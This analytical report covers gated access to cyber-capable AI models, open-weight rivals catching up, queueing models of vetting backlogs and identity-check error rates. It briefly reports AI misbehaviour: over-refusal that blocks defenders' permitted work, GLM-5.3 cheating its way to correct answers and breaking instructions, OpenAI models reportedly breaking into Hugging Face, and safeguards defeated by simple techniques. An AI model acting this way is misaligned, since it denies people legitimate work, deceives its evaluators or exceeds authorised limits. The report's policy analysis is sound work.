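Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but withheld the model files so it could test and strengthen its safeguards. For two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, under a tiered access program described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks, and it wrote on the download page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability had developed faster than expected. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training.

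KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) collected the company's figures, which show the model's ExploitBench score rising from 24.4 to 54.4. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" (quoted in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

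The restriction ended when Z.ai published the files on August 28. It had lasted as long as Anthropic's current target for processing a single Red Team application. Such a restriction can only delay wider access, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release. Still, the episode shows that a developer of open-weight models can see a reason to give defenders access first.

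Downloading a model is also easier than running it. KIberblick put the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle, and called the hardware hurdle brutal. Small teams have to rent a server or pay a hosting company, which is still much quicker than a vetting review.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested the released GLM-5.3 in September. They concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In their simulated misuse tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never defeated those of the Claude models. Anthropic sells the gated alternative, so it has an interest in this comparison, but its researchers also granted that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. They cited a CAISI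 assessment of September 17, which ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 gives security professionals some reason for caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model succeeded in multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. A tester with permission to attack one client's system needs a tool that stays within the agreed limits. Closed models have the same fault, though. OpenAI's own models, for example, broke into Hugging Face.

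### The lead at the end of 2026

GLM-5.3 ranked highest among open-weight models in the research group Epoch AI's comparison of models on a cybersecurity index. Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its score matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23.

On the same day, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available tools can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, a version trained without the cut scored 90.5%, and the released version scored 81%. The cut had a modest effect,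 removing about a sixth of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so users who wanted a model better at exploiting flaws could get one elsewhere.

In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic had gated in June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) concludes that the two performed about equally on three new cyber ranges with stronger protections. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. In a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, which starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. With so few attempts, these differences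 are too small to rank the models. A successful Kimi run cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks.

Neither model solved Zero Energy, the range with the strongest protections and no planted route, in 12 attempts each. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off. The value of approval therefore varies greatly with the target. An open-weight model may be enough for testing a small, ordinary network, but the best closed model is much more useful to a defender who needs to know whether a well-protected network would withstand an attack.

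| Tester | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | Closed frontier of the time | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Barry, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |
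| AISI, December 2026, ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 | About 4.5 |

Open-weight models have now made the same jump on the cyber ranges that closed models made in April, after about the usual lag. This time AISI did not test exploit development, which had been Kimi K3's weakest skill.

The evidence for biology is thinner but supports the same conclusion. The nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology requests. CAISI likewise found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. A virologist who can't get an answer from Claude may therefore get one from GLM-5.2 without being vetted.

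### Who has switched

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion is the best-documented case. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters on July 22 that the switch happened the previous week and that OpenAI made its announcement on July 21, so approval came at most about a week after the switch. That was quick, and OpenAI had good reason to hurry because its models had caused the breach, but Hugging Face's analysis of the intrusion had taken only hours.

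Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argued that having to change models delayed the response, and that most organizations could not have switched at all. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as a business and had people who knew how to set one up during a crisis. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when a model blocks legitimate work. In Bianco's view, closed models reasoned so much better a few months earlier that the penalty was worth accepting. Since then, the filters have tightened and open models have closed most of the gap. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their model refuses and to keep a fallback ready.

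Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, had a similar experience with a planned task. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security problems in OpenWorker, an open-source agent that Ng's team had written. One stopped early and the other proposed handing the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Anthropic says that users need no approval to review their own source code, so a faster verification program would not have solved the problem. Ng does not mention applying for verification.

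Bitcoin developers complained loudest about gated access. After thieves began exploiting a flaw in Coldcard hardware wallets on July 30 and stole well over $100 million, volunteers used AI to audit open-source Bitcoin software. By August 8 they had scanned 501 projects and produced 7,958 findings, of which they rated 1,280 high or critical, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. They spent most of their computing budget on Chinese open-weight models. Maintainers confirmed many of the serious findings, but the article doesn't give an overall false-alarm rate.

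One of the leaders, Rob Hamilton, runs a Bitcoin insurance company and had passed OpenAI's identity check months before. OpenAI's model still blocked further analysis of code in which Hamilton had already responsibly reported a problem, and Hamilton announced a return to Chinese models. Days later, Hamilton got access to Daybreak Blue and was blocked again within 19 minutes. Hamilton was an approved user who left because of what approval allowed, not how long it took. On August 10, more than 70 organizations signed an open letter asking the AI companies for clear trusted-access programs for people who defend open-source and digital-asset software. The signatories evidently thought that better access as well as open models would help them.

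Security vendors have mostly added models instead of leaving the closed ones. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), fifteen of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance in July (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks). The alliance proposed a design that lets a product pass a task to another model when the first one declines it. Vendors would have reason to use several models even if none ever refused, because in tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which TechTarget also cited, no single model detected more than 40% of the flaws and the leading models found largely different ones.

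These accounts show that switching is possible and that capable people have done it, but not how common it is. None of them counts the users who left, and people who got approval and carried on working had little reason to write about it. Many of the writers also have something to gain. Hugging Face hosts open models, Ng was promoting OpenWorker, and the vendors sell the flexibility they recommend. Soni and Singh reported that GLM-5.2 had climbed the usage charts of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, but those charts cover every kind of work, and the model's low price may also explain its rise.

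None of the accounts describes someone who applied, waited, and gave up because of the wait, so they give little support to the claim that slow vetting drives people away. Hugging Face had not applied, Ng's team was blocked on work that should have been open to everyone, and Hamilton had already passed a check. All of the accounts date from July to September, before Anthropic opened Mythos to applications and set a two-day target for its lowest tier. A company could test the claim from its own records by comparing how much approved, rejected and still-waiting applicants use its models in the following months.

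### What a wait costs

The cost of a wait can still be worked out in principle. Suppose that a user runs an open-weight model while waiting and changes to the gated model on approval. The user gains nothing from the application during the wait and gains the difference between the two models on every day after it. Applying is then worthwhile if

p × Δ × (T − W) > c

where p is the chance of approval, Δ is the daily advantage of the gated model over the open one, T is the number of days the need lasts, W is the wait in days, and c is the cost of applying in the same units as Δ. If the need ends before the decision, so that T is smaller than W, the benefit is zero.

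The share of the possible benefit that survives the wait is (T − W)/T. It depends heavily on the length of the job:

| Length of the need | Share left after a 2-day wait | Share left after a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (an incident) | 33% | 0% |
| 14 days | 86% | 0% |
| 30 days | 93% | 53% |
| 90 days | 98% | 84% |
| 365 days | 99% | 96% |

Cutting the wait for access from 14 days to two makes applying worthwhile for a two-week penetration test, which would otherwise be over by the time access arrived, but it adds only three percentage points to the share of a year-long project spent with access.

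The time spent on paperwork also raises the minimum job length at which applying is worthwhile. Suppose the gated model saves an analyst an hour a day, the application takes six hours, and the chance of approval is 80%. The analyst needs 6 ÷ (0.8 × 1) = 7.5 days of use after approval to recover the time spent applying. The job must therefore last at least 9.5 days if the wait for approval is two days, and 21.5 days if it is two weeks. If only 40% of such applicants succeed, the 7.5 days become 15. Uncertain criteria therefore deter applicants as a long queue does, and adding reviewers would not fix that.

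Speed matters only if Δ is positive. Hugging Face needed to keep its data in-house, so the open model was the better tool regardless of which model was more skilled. For exploit work, Δ may be negative even after approval. Anthropic's filters still block Defense Access members on nearly all such tasks, so an open-weight model that attempts them is more useful to these members than a stronger one that is blocked at the first prompt. Hamilton's 19 minutes with Daybreak Blue are another example.

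The review time, T, can start before an emergency. A hospital that has ten three-day incidents a year gets no help from the gated model if it applies at the start of each one and the review takes 14 days. If it applies once, beforehand, it has the model for every incident after the first two weeks. OpenAI has now given Hugging Face access, so Hugging Face would not have to wait next time. A slow review does little harm to people who can foresee needing access, provided they know to apply early.

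A two-day wait for access uses up about 1.6% of a four-month head start over attackers, and a 14-day wait uses up about 11%. For a seven-month head start, the figures are about 1% and 7%. Applicants lost much more of the head start before they could apply at all. Anthropic opened applications for its Mythos models on October 6, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. An independent researcher who applied on the first day and waited the nine to eleven days Anthropic then allowed itself would have had Mythos for about a week before Kimi, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. The early partners had Mythos for months before that. Kimi's files were not available to download until November, so the researcher would have had slightly more than a week's lead over attackers who needed a private copy.

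Losing 11% of the lead would be more serious if it happened with every model. If a program made its members reapply for each release, and a new model arrived every four months, a 14-day review would delay their access by 42 days a year. If approval carries over, they lose 14 days in the first year and none after that, because they get each new model on the day it appears, with its full lead over the open ones. This makes it easier for a program to justify a careful first review. Anthropic's rules for its tiers already cover Mythos 5.2, which came out a month after the tiers opened. OpenAI's approvals carry over less well, since Daybreak Blue members need a separate approval to get the most from Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber requires yet another. An approval that suited a weaker model may not suit a much stronger one, but OpenAI could recheck members while they keep their existing access. During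 the wait, they would then miss only the new model's improvements over the old one.

### Do open models make gating pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that nobody can keep such capabilities from malicious actors for long, and that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Uren recommended that they spend less effort on strong guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems. The main example was a lone, not very skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren thinks ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model and that a freely available one would now work as well.

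The forecast about capability has largely proved correct. Six months later, an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, although it builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too large to run on a desktop computer. However, the example supports a different conclusion from the one Uren drew. The two closed models flagged a total of ten violations across more than 1,000 sessions because the hacker's requests looked like authorized work. This is a reason to check who the user is rather than rely on filters alone. A verification program would have required the hacker to provide evidence of authorization, which is harder to produce than a plausible request.

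Open release may also do too little harm to justify a gate. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisited an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of unusual damage. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", then followed. Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

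Lambert's observation is hard to interpret because selected defenders had already used Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano and colleagues credit that head start with the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the companies repaired most of their vulnerabilities, gating may partly explain the quiet September. If they did not, gating helped less than Anthropic thinks. This second case is a real possibility, since volunteers had repaired only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. The October disclosures don't show which is true, because defenders who find and report more flaws also produce more disclosures.

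The head start matters most where fixes are slow to reach users. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update reached users, for about $1,000 each. Lambert notes that such an attack is one step in a longer chain, since the attacker still has to get a victim to visit a malicious page. Even so, a software maker that takes weeks to ship a fix now exposes its users to attack by anyone with a modest budget, and vetting more defenders would not change that exposure.

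The best reply to Uren is that frontier models keep gaining new abilities. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, OpenAI's Astra models were breaking into a network that neither of them could. AISI thinks that this ability, too, is likely to reach open-weight models during 2027. Until then, defenders with access can use it to look for weaknesses that nobody planted, while attackers without access would have to steal an account or a model. So a gate can give defenders a lead of several months on each new ability, though it won't keep that ability from attackers permanently. The lead is useful only if the program admits enough defenders early and they repair what they find. If the lead shrank to a few weeks, a 14-day review would use up most of it, and Uren would be right about this purpose of gating.

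Some analysts draw a more moderate conclusion from the same facts. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that legitimate defenders are at a disadvantage when they face restrictions and attackers can use capable open models, and that the gap will widen. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the restrictions give Chinese developers an opening but opposed simply removing the restrictions. Kothari wants AI companies to replace blanket refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to build with their tiers.

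## How queues form and how much capacity prevents them

How long applicants wait depends on how quickly applications arrive, how quickly reviewers can decide them, and how much both rates vary. Queueing theory relates these quantities. According to Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a guide for hospital managers, A. K. Erlang developed the theory in 1904 to work out how much capacity the Danish telephone system needed. The theory's simpler formulas need very little data, but the AI companies publish almost none, so the examples below use hypothetical review teams with invented figures.

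### Backlog, arrivals and waiting time

The average backlog equals the number of applications that arrive per day times the average number of days each one waits for a decision. John Little proved this in 1961, and the result now carries Little's name:

L = λW

Here L is the backlog, λ (lambda) is the number of applications per day, and W is the average wait in days. If 180 people apply each day and wait five days on average, about 900 applications are pending at any time.

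The law works because a person standing in line is also accumulating waiting time, as Little (2011) pointed out in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. Suppose a program adds up all the days its applicants spent waiting over a year. Dividing the total by 365 gives the average backlog, and dividing it by the number of applicants gives the average wait. Both averages come from the same total, so any two of these numbers (the average backlog, the average wait and the number of applicants) are enough to calculate the third.

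Little's law holds whatever order reviewers work in, even when applications come in bursts, and it applies to each tier separately. A manager can therefore use it to check a reported average wait. If a program receives 180 applications a day and has 2,700 pending, the average wait is 15 days. A reported average of two days would probably cover only cases already decided, which leaves out the people who have waited longest. To keep the true average at two days, the program would have to hold its backlog to about 360.

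### Clearing the backlog after a launch

The time needed to clear a backlog is its size divided by spare capacity, which is the number of applications a team can decide each day minus the number it receives. For example, if a team can decide 200 applications a day and normally receives 180, its spare capacity is 20. If the release of a new model then brings in 6,000 extra applications at once, clearing them takes 300 days. Doubling the team's capacity to 400 raises its spare capacity to 220 and cuts the time to about 27 days.

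| Decisions per day | Spare decisions per day | Days to clear 6,000 applications | Wait for someone who applies just after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 300 | 30 days |
| 220 | 40 | 150 | 27 days |
| 250 | 70 | 86 | 24 days |
| 300 | 120 | 50 | 20 days |
| 400 | 220 | 27 | 15 days |

A 10% increase in capacity halves the recovery time because it doubles the spare capacity. It helps people who apply in the first days after the launch much less, because they still have nearly 6,000 files ahead of them.

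Most of the delay falls on people who were not part of the surge. Over the 300 days, 54,000 ordinary applicants join the line behind the original 6,000. The 60,000 applicants wait an average of 15 days each, or 900,000 days in total. Doubling capacity at the start would reduce the total to about 82,000 days. The US government's security clearance backlog likewise lasted far longer than any one surge in demand.

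A team that plans around its quiet months may not notice that it is understaffed. If a launch like this one happened every four months, the extra applications would average 50 a day, and the team would need to decide 230 a day to keep up. With a capacity of 200, each launch would begin with 3,600 more undecided applications than the one before. The team's utilization, meaning applications received as a share of capacity, would be 90% on an ordinary day but would average 115% once launches were included.

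A model launch can bring in applicants who want the new abilities, as well as existing users whose work the stronger safeguards now block. In the message that interrupted van de Meer's session in September, Anthropic explained that Opus 5.5 was more capable than earlier models and therefore had stronger safeguards, which could sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer also published an application guide, which may have prompted others to apply.

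### Why waits grow steeply near full capacity

A team needs more capacity than its average demand. In Green's example, an average of ten patients an hour arrive at an emergency room where each doctor can treat two an hour. Five doctors could treat exactly ten, but the hospital needs at least six. When few patients arrive, some doctors are idle, and they can't save that time for a busy evening. With five doctors, the hospital would never make up the lost time, and the line would keep growing.

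Waits also become long well before utilization reaches 100%. For a single reviewer, the average time from application to decision is one divided by the difference between the number of cases the reviewer can decide per day and the number that arrive:

Average time to a decision = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ (mu) is decisions per day and λ is applications per day. The formula assumes that applications arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. For a specialist who takes five days per case, so that μ is 0.2, it gives these results:

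| Utilization | Applications per day | Average days from application to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 50 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 100 |
| 99% | 0.198 | 500 |

The step from 80% to 90% adds only one case every 50 days, yet it doubles the wait.

In the 90% row, the specialist receives 0.18 cases a day, about one every five and a half days, and is idle a tenth of the time. Applicants still wait 50 days on average, including five days for the review itself. If a second specialist shared the same line, that average would fall to about six days, according to Green's formula for several reviewers. Doubling the staff increases spare capacity elevenfold, from 0.02 cases a day to 0.22.

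Individual waits vary widely around these averages. With one specialist who takes cases in order, only about a quarter of applicants get a decision within two weeks, and one in ten waits more than 115 days. With two specialists, about 90% get a decision within two weeks. A program that promises every applicant a decision within two weeks therefore needs an average decision time well below that.

These figures describe a queue that has run under the same conditions for a long time. The lone specialist's queue would take more than a year to approach the 50-day average if it started empty, so an understaffed program can look healthy for its first few months. Anthropic opened its tiers in October and soon warned of delays for Red Team Access. An initial surge is the more likely cause, since a slow build-up could hardly have produced delays so quickly.

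### How uneven work lengthens the wait

John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that drops the assumption about how much review times vary. The average wait before a review starts is roughly the average review time, multiplied by a factor for utilization and a factor for unevenness. Lecture notes in Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System* write it in this form:

Wait before review ≈ τ × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Cₐ² + Cₛ²)/2

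τ (tau) is the average review time and ρ (rho) is utilization. Cₐ measures how irregularly applications arrive and Cₛ how much review times differ, each as the standard deviation divided by the average. A value of zero means perfect regularity. The single-reviewer formula corresponds to a value of one for both, which makes the last factor equal to one. The lone specialist's applicants then wait 5 × 9 × 1 = 45 days before the five-day review begins.

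If every review took exactly five days, the last factor would fall to a half and the wait to 22.5 days. Suppose instead that nine cases in ten take two days and the tenth takes 32, perhaps because it involves a foreign company with unclear owners. The average is still five days and the specialist is no busier, but the wait rises to about 95 days because the few very long cases hold up everyone behind them. Standard evidence requirements, such as Anthropic's list of credentials that it can check in a public registry, help partly because they make review times more alike.

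### Surges and thin staffing

The routine team and the lone specialist both run at 90% utilization, but on ordinary days applicants wait far longer for the specialist. If the routine team has 20 reviewers who each decide ten applications a day, an applicant waits an average of about 13 working minutes before someone opens the file, compared with 45 days for the specialist. The routine wait is shorter partly because each review takes less time. Team size accounts for the rest, because with 20 reviewers someone is usually about to finish a case, and one slow file holds up only one of them. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* explains this economy of scale, which lets a larger team keep its members busier without long waits.

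Large routine queues therefore tend to fail because of surges, and small expert queues because they have too few staff. A manager of the routine team needs a plan for bringing in extra reviewers within days, since hiring and training them after a launch would take longer than the surge should last. A manager of the expert team needs at least two people who can do the work and has to accept that they will often be idle. When two specialists share 0.18 cases a day, each is free more than half the time. This spare capacity cuts the wait from 50 days to six, though it looks wasteful in a budget.

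Anthropic's Defense Access requires little paperwork, so it should behave like the routine queue. Specialized Access, for which Anthropic and the US government review applicants jointly, is closer to the expert queue. If the government has only one or two people for these reviews, its staffing would determine the wait, however many reviewers Anthropic hired.

Small teams can also shorten waits by sharing a single list of cases. If two specialists each keep their own list and each receive 0.18 cases a day, applicants wait 50 days on average. If both take the next case from a shared list, the average falls to about 26 days with no extra staff. The improvement is smaller when the two lists hold very different kinds of work, because long cases from one then delay short cases from the other.

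### Ways to relieve a queue, and what they cost

Automated first checks, such as OpenAI's identity verification for individuals, let a program decide simple cases without a reviewer. If they settled half of the routine team's applications, including half of the surge, the recovery would take 27 days, the same as with twice the staff. The actual benefit would be smaller, because reviewers would be left with the hard cases. If reviewers had spent 30 minutes on each easy application and 66 on each difficult one, automating the easy half would remove only about 31% of their work, and the recovery would take 54 days. The program also risks repeating one error across many accounts, as OpenAI did with Daybreak Blue, and an impostor who finds a way past a fixed check can use it again.

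A program can also reduce the harm from a wait without shortening it, as Anthropic does by granting a lower tier, Defense Access, during the review. A company that mainly responds to intrusions then loses little by waiting, but Defense Access does little for a penetration tester who needs exploits. Because applicants get Defense Access while they wait, someone who wants only that tier but has the documents for Red Team Access loses nothing by applying for both, which lengthens the slower queue.

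Reviewing organizations instead of individuals cuts the number of applications. PYMNTS reported that companies could ask OpenAI for team-wide access, and a single Red Team approval at Anthropic covers up to 75 people. If an organization's application takes three times as long to review as an individual's but covers ten people, the work per person falls by 70%. Anthropic also lets an approved organization add people from the team named in its application without reapplying. Anthropic's reviewers don't examine every tester, so the program relies on employers to vet their own staff. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks, issue their own devices and control outbound network traffic. One mistaken approval can therefore let in dozens of people. Researchers with no employer still need individual reviews.

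Priority lanes help people whose need is urgent but make everyone else wait longer. If one in five of the lone specialist's cases is urgent and goes to the front of the line, urgent applicants wait about five and a half days for their review to start, while the others wait 55 days instead of 45. The average stays at 45. If the program accepts every claim of urgency, most applicants will make one and the lane will no longer shorten the wait for urgent cases, so reviewers have to spend time checking claims. A hospital could show an incident report, for example, although staff in the middle of an intrusion may have no time to write one.

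Reviewing quick cases first reduces the average wait. In the uneven example, where nine cases in ten take two days and the tenth takes 32, the average wait before review falls from 95 days to about 27. Short cases wait 14 days, but long ones wait 141. A program can do this only if it can tell from the form which cases will be quick. In practice, sorting this way would favour established firms with registry entries over smaller firms with unusual records.

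Narrower filters reduce the number of applications. A 10% cut in the lone specialist's cases, from 0.18 a day to 0.162, would bring the average down from 50 days to 26. For the routine team, a 10% cut in both ordinary and surge applications would reduce the recovery from 300 days to 142. People whose work the filters stop blocking would also no longer need to apply, which hiring cannot achieve. In October, Anthropic wrote that it was still working to reduce false positives for secure coding. But a filter that lets more honest work through will probably also let through some harmful requests from people nobody has checked. Building a more precise filter also takes engineers' time, and a new model may need a new filter.

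### Applicants who give up and applicants who return

An overloaded queue can look stable if enough people leave it. Green describes customers who see a long line and never join, and others who join but give up, whom emergency departments record as having "left without being seen". Technion's *Multi-Server Queues* (2005) states formally that a queue whose customers have limited patience is always stable, even when demand exceeds capacity.

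In the earlier example, a program receives 300 applications a day and can decide 250. If 2% of the people waiting give up each day, the backlog stops growing at 2,500, because 50 people then leave daily without a decision. Those who don't give up wait about nine days. A manager would see a steady backlog, a moderate wait and fully occupied staff, but the program would be losing one applicant in six. A stable backlog is therefore weak evidence that a company has enough reviewers.

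Applicants who leave the queue are unlikely to be a random sample. People with a three-day emergency or a capable open-weight model at hand have the most reason to leave, while those with a year-long project can wait. The program would then see mostly patient applicants and might conclude that speed doesn't matter much. People who never apply are even harder to count because they leave no record. Anthropic's public warning about Red Team delays helps applicants plan, but it probably also discourages some people from applying.

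Anthropic's rules also hide departures because applicants can't cancel. Applications stay in the queue after the applicants lose interest, and reviewers eventually spend time on them. An approval may count as a success even if the applicant moved to GLM-5.3 weeks earlier. A better measure would be the share of approved accounts that activate and use their access, along with a short survey of those that don't.

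Reapplications distort the figures in the opposite direction, making demand look larger than the number of applicants. If 160 new people apply each day and a quarter of all decisions lead to another application, the team receives 160 ÷ 0.75, or about 213 applications a day. A team that can decide 200 a day could handle each person once, but the repeats overload it. Anthropic's rules cause some repeats, since an applicant who used the wrong organization's account must apply again. Anthropic sometimes avoids a repeat by asking for a missing document within the same application.

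Repeat applications also inflate the rejection rate. If every applicant failed twice and succeeded on the third attempt, two-thirds of decisions would be rejections even though the program admitted everyone. Counting applicants instead of applications would correct this. It would also let a manager see whether a backlog is growing because of new demand, which calls for more reviewers, or because of unclear instructions, which the program can quickly rewrite.

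## Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Reviewers who decide every application on time can still approve an attacker or reject a hospital's only analyst. In mid-2026, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly".

### What a check establishes

Reviewers can check an applicant's identity, affiliation, competence and record. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard for identity checks, the reviewer collects enough information to single out one person, confirms that the documents are genuine and agree with reliable records, and then confirms that the applicant is the person the documents describe, often by comparing a selfie with the photo. The program then knows who the applicant is and whom to hold responsible, but an attacker with a valid passport would also pass.

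An affiliation check shows that an organization exists and that the applicant belongs to it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers of advanced AI computing, in which the provider compares a customer's declared use with official records of its line of business. The paper treats this check as one layer of enforcement, because a customer can hide behind a shell company.

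Certificates and credits for reported flaws show competence, but attackers can be competent too, and a skilled attacker would do more damage with access than a clumsy one. A long record of reporting flaws responsibly is the closest thing to evidence of intent and is hard to fake, but it covers only the past conduct that other people noticed.

Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they will do once approved. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, illustrates this with a society without deception, where a border officer would believe a traveller's word about who she is but might still refuse her entry.

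### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them (1%) intend misuse. If the check rejects 90% of these attackers and 5% of legitimate applicants, it approves 10 attackers and turns away 495 legitimate applicants. Only 90 of the 585 people rejected, or 15%, are attackers. About one in 940 of the 9,415 people approved is an attacker, compared with one in 100 applicants.

Most of the rejections are wrong even though the check is right about 95% of honest people, because there are 99 honest people for every attacker. The balance changes quickly with the base rate:

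| Share who intend misuse | Attackers admitted | Legitimate applicants rejected | Share of the rejected who were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 2% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to their programs, and the companies may not know either, since an attacker who gets in and stays quiet looks like any other member. The base rate can also change. An attacker who is satisfied with an open-weight model has little reason to submit identification, so good open models may reduce the number of attackers who apply, but they also reduce the number of impatient honest applicants.

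A program can reduce wrong rejections by giving the 585 rejected files to a more careful reviewer. If that reviewer approves 80% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the attackers, wrong rejections fall from 495 to 99, but the number of attackers with access nearly doubles, from ten to 19. This requires 585 careful reviews instead of 10,000, which matters a great deal to a program short of expert staff.

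### Measured error rates

The 90% and the 5% are invented. Tests of commercial software give real figures, though only for the identity part of a review.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products with the US General Services Administration, which recruited 3,991 people to photograph their identity cards and faces with their own phones. The study measured each product's false negative rate, the share of genuine people it rejected for any reason, including a poor photo. The best product rejected 10.5% and the worst 53.1%. In the example, those rates would turn away about 1,040 and 5,260 legitimate applicants instead of 495. The study left out people who gave up partway through, and it did not test impostors.

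In a 2025 trial of separate components, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested whether seven document checkers could tell genuine identity documents from forgeries that a government investigators' laboratory helped supply. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven had a false acceptance rate (the share of forgeries passed) too high to meet the government's minimum, and four had too high a false rejection rate (the share of genuine documents refused). One refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still passed over 10% of the forgeries.

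The two strongest entries made opposite trade-offs. Microblink's accepted few forgeries, while Incode's rarely rejected an honest person, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers DHS's tests of 18 systems that judge whether a selfie shows a live person or a fake such as a photograph. Matching the selfie to the document was the easiest step for the systems, and ten of 16 met the minimum.

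| Check | Impostors or forgeries accepted | Genuine cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| NIST limit, documents | 10% | 10% |
| NIST limit, face matching | 0.01% | 1% |
| Microblink, documents | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode, documents | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Paravision, live face | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia, live face | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Five complete products, Fatima and colleagues | Not measured | 10.5% to 53.1% |

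An applicant has to pass every step, so wrong rejections add up. If Microblink's document check, Paravision's live-face check and a face matcher at NIST's limit made their mistakes independently, together they would reject about 4.6% of honest people. A 5% rate is therefore roughly what a program could get by combining some of the systems that did best in laboratory tests. Results were worse in the government study, where people did the checks in places like kitchens and on old phones.

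The 90% catch rate is harder to defend because someone who applies under their own name presents no forgery. If half of the 100 attackers did that, a perfect document checker would stop only 50, and the checks on affiliation, competence and record would have to catch 40 of the other 50 to reach 90%. Neither company has published error rates for those checks.

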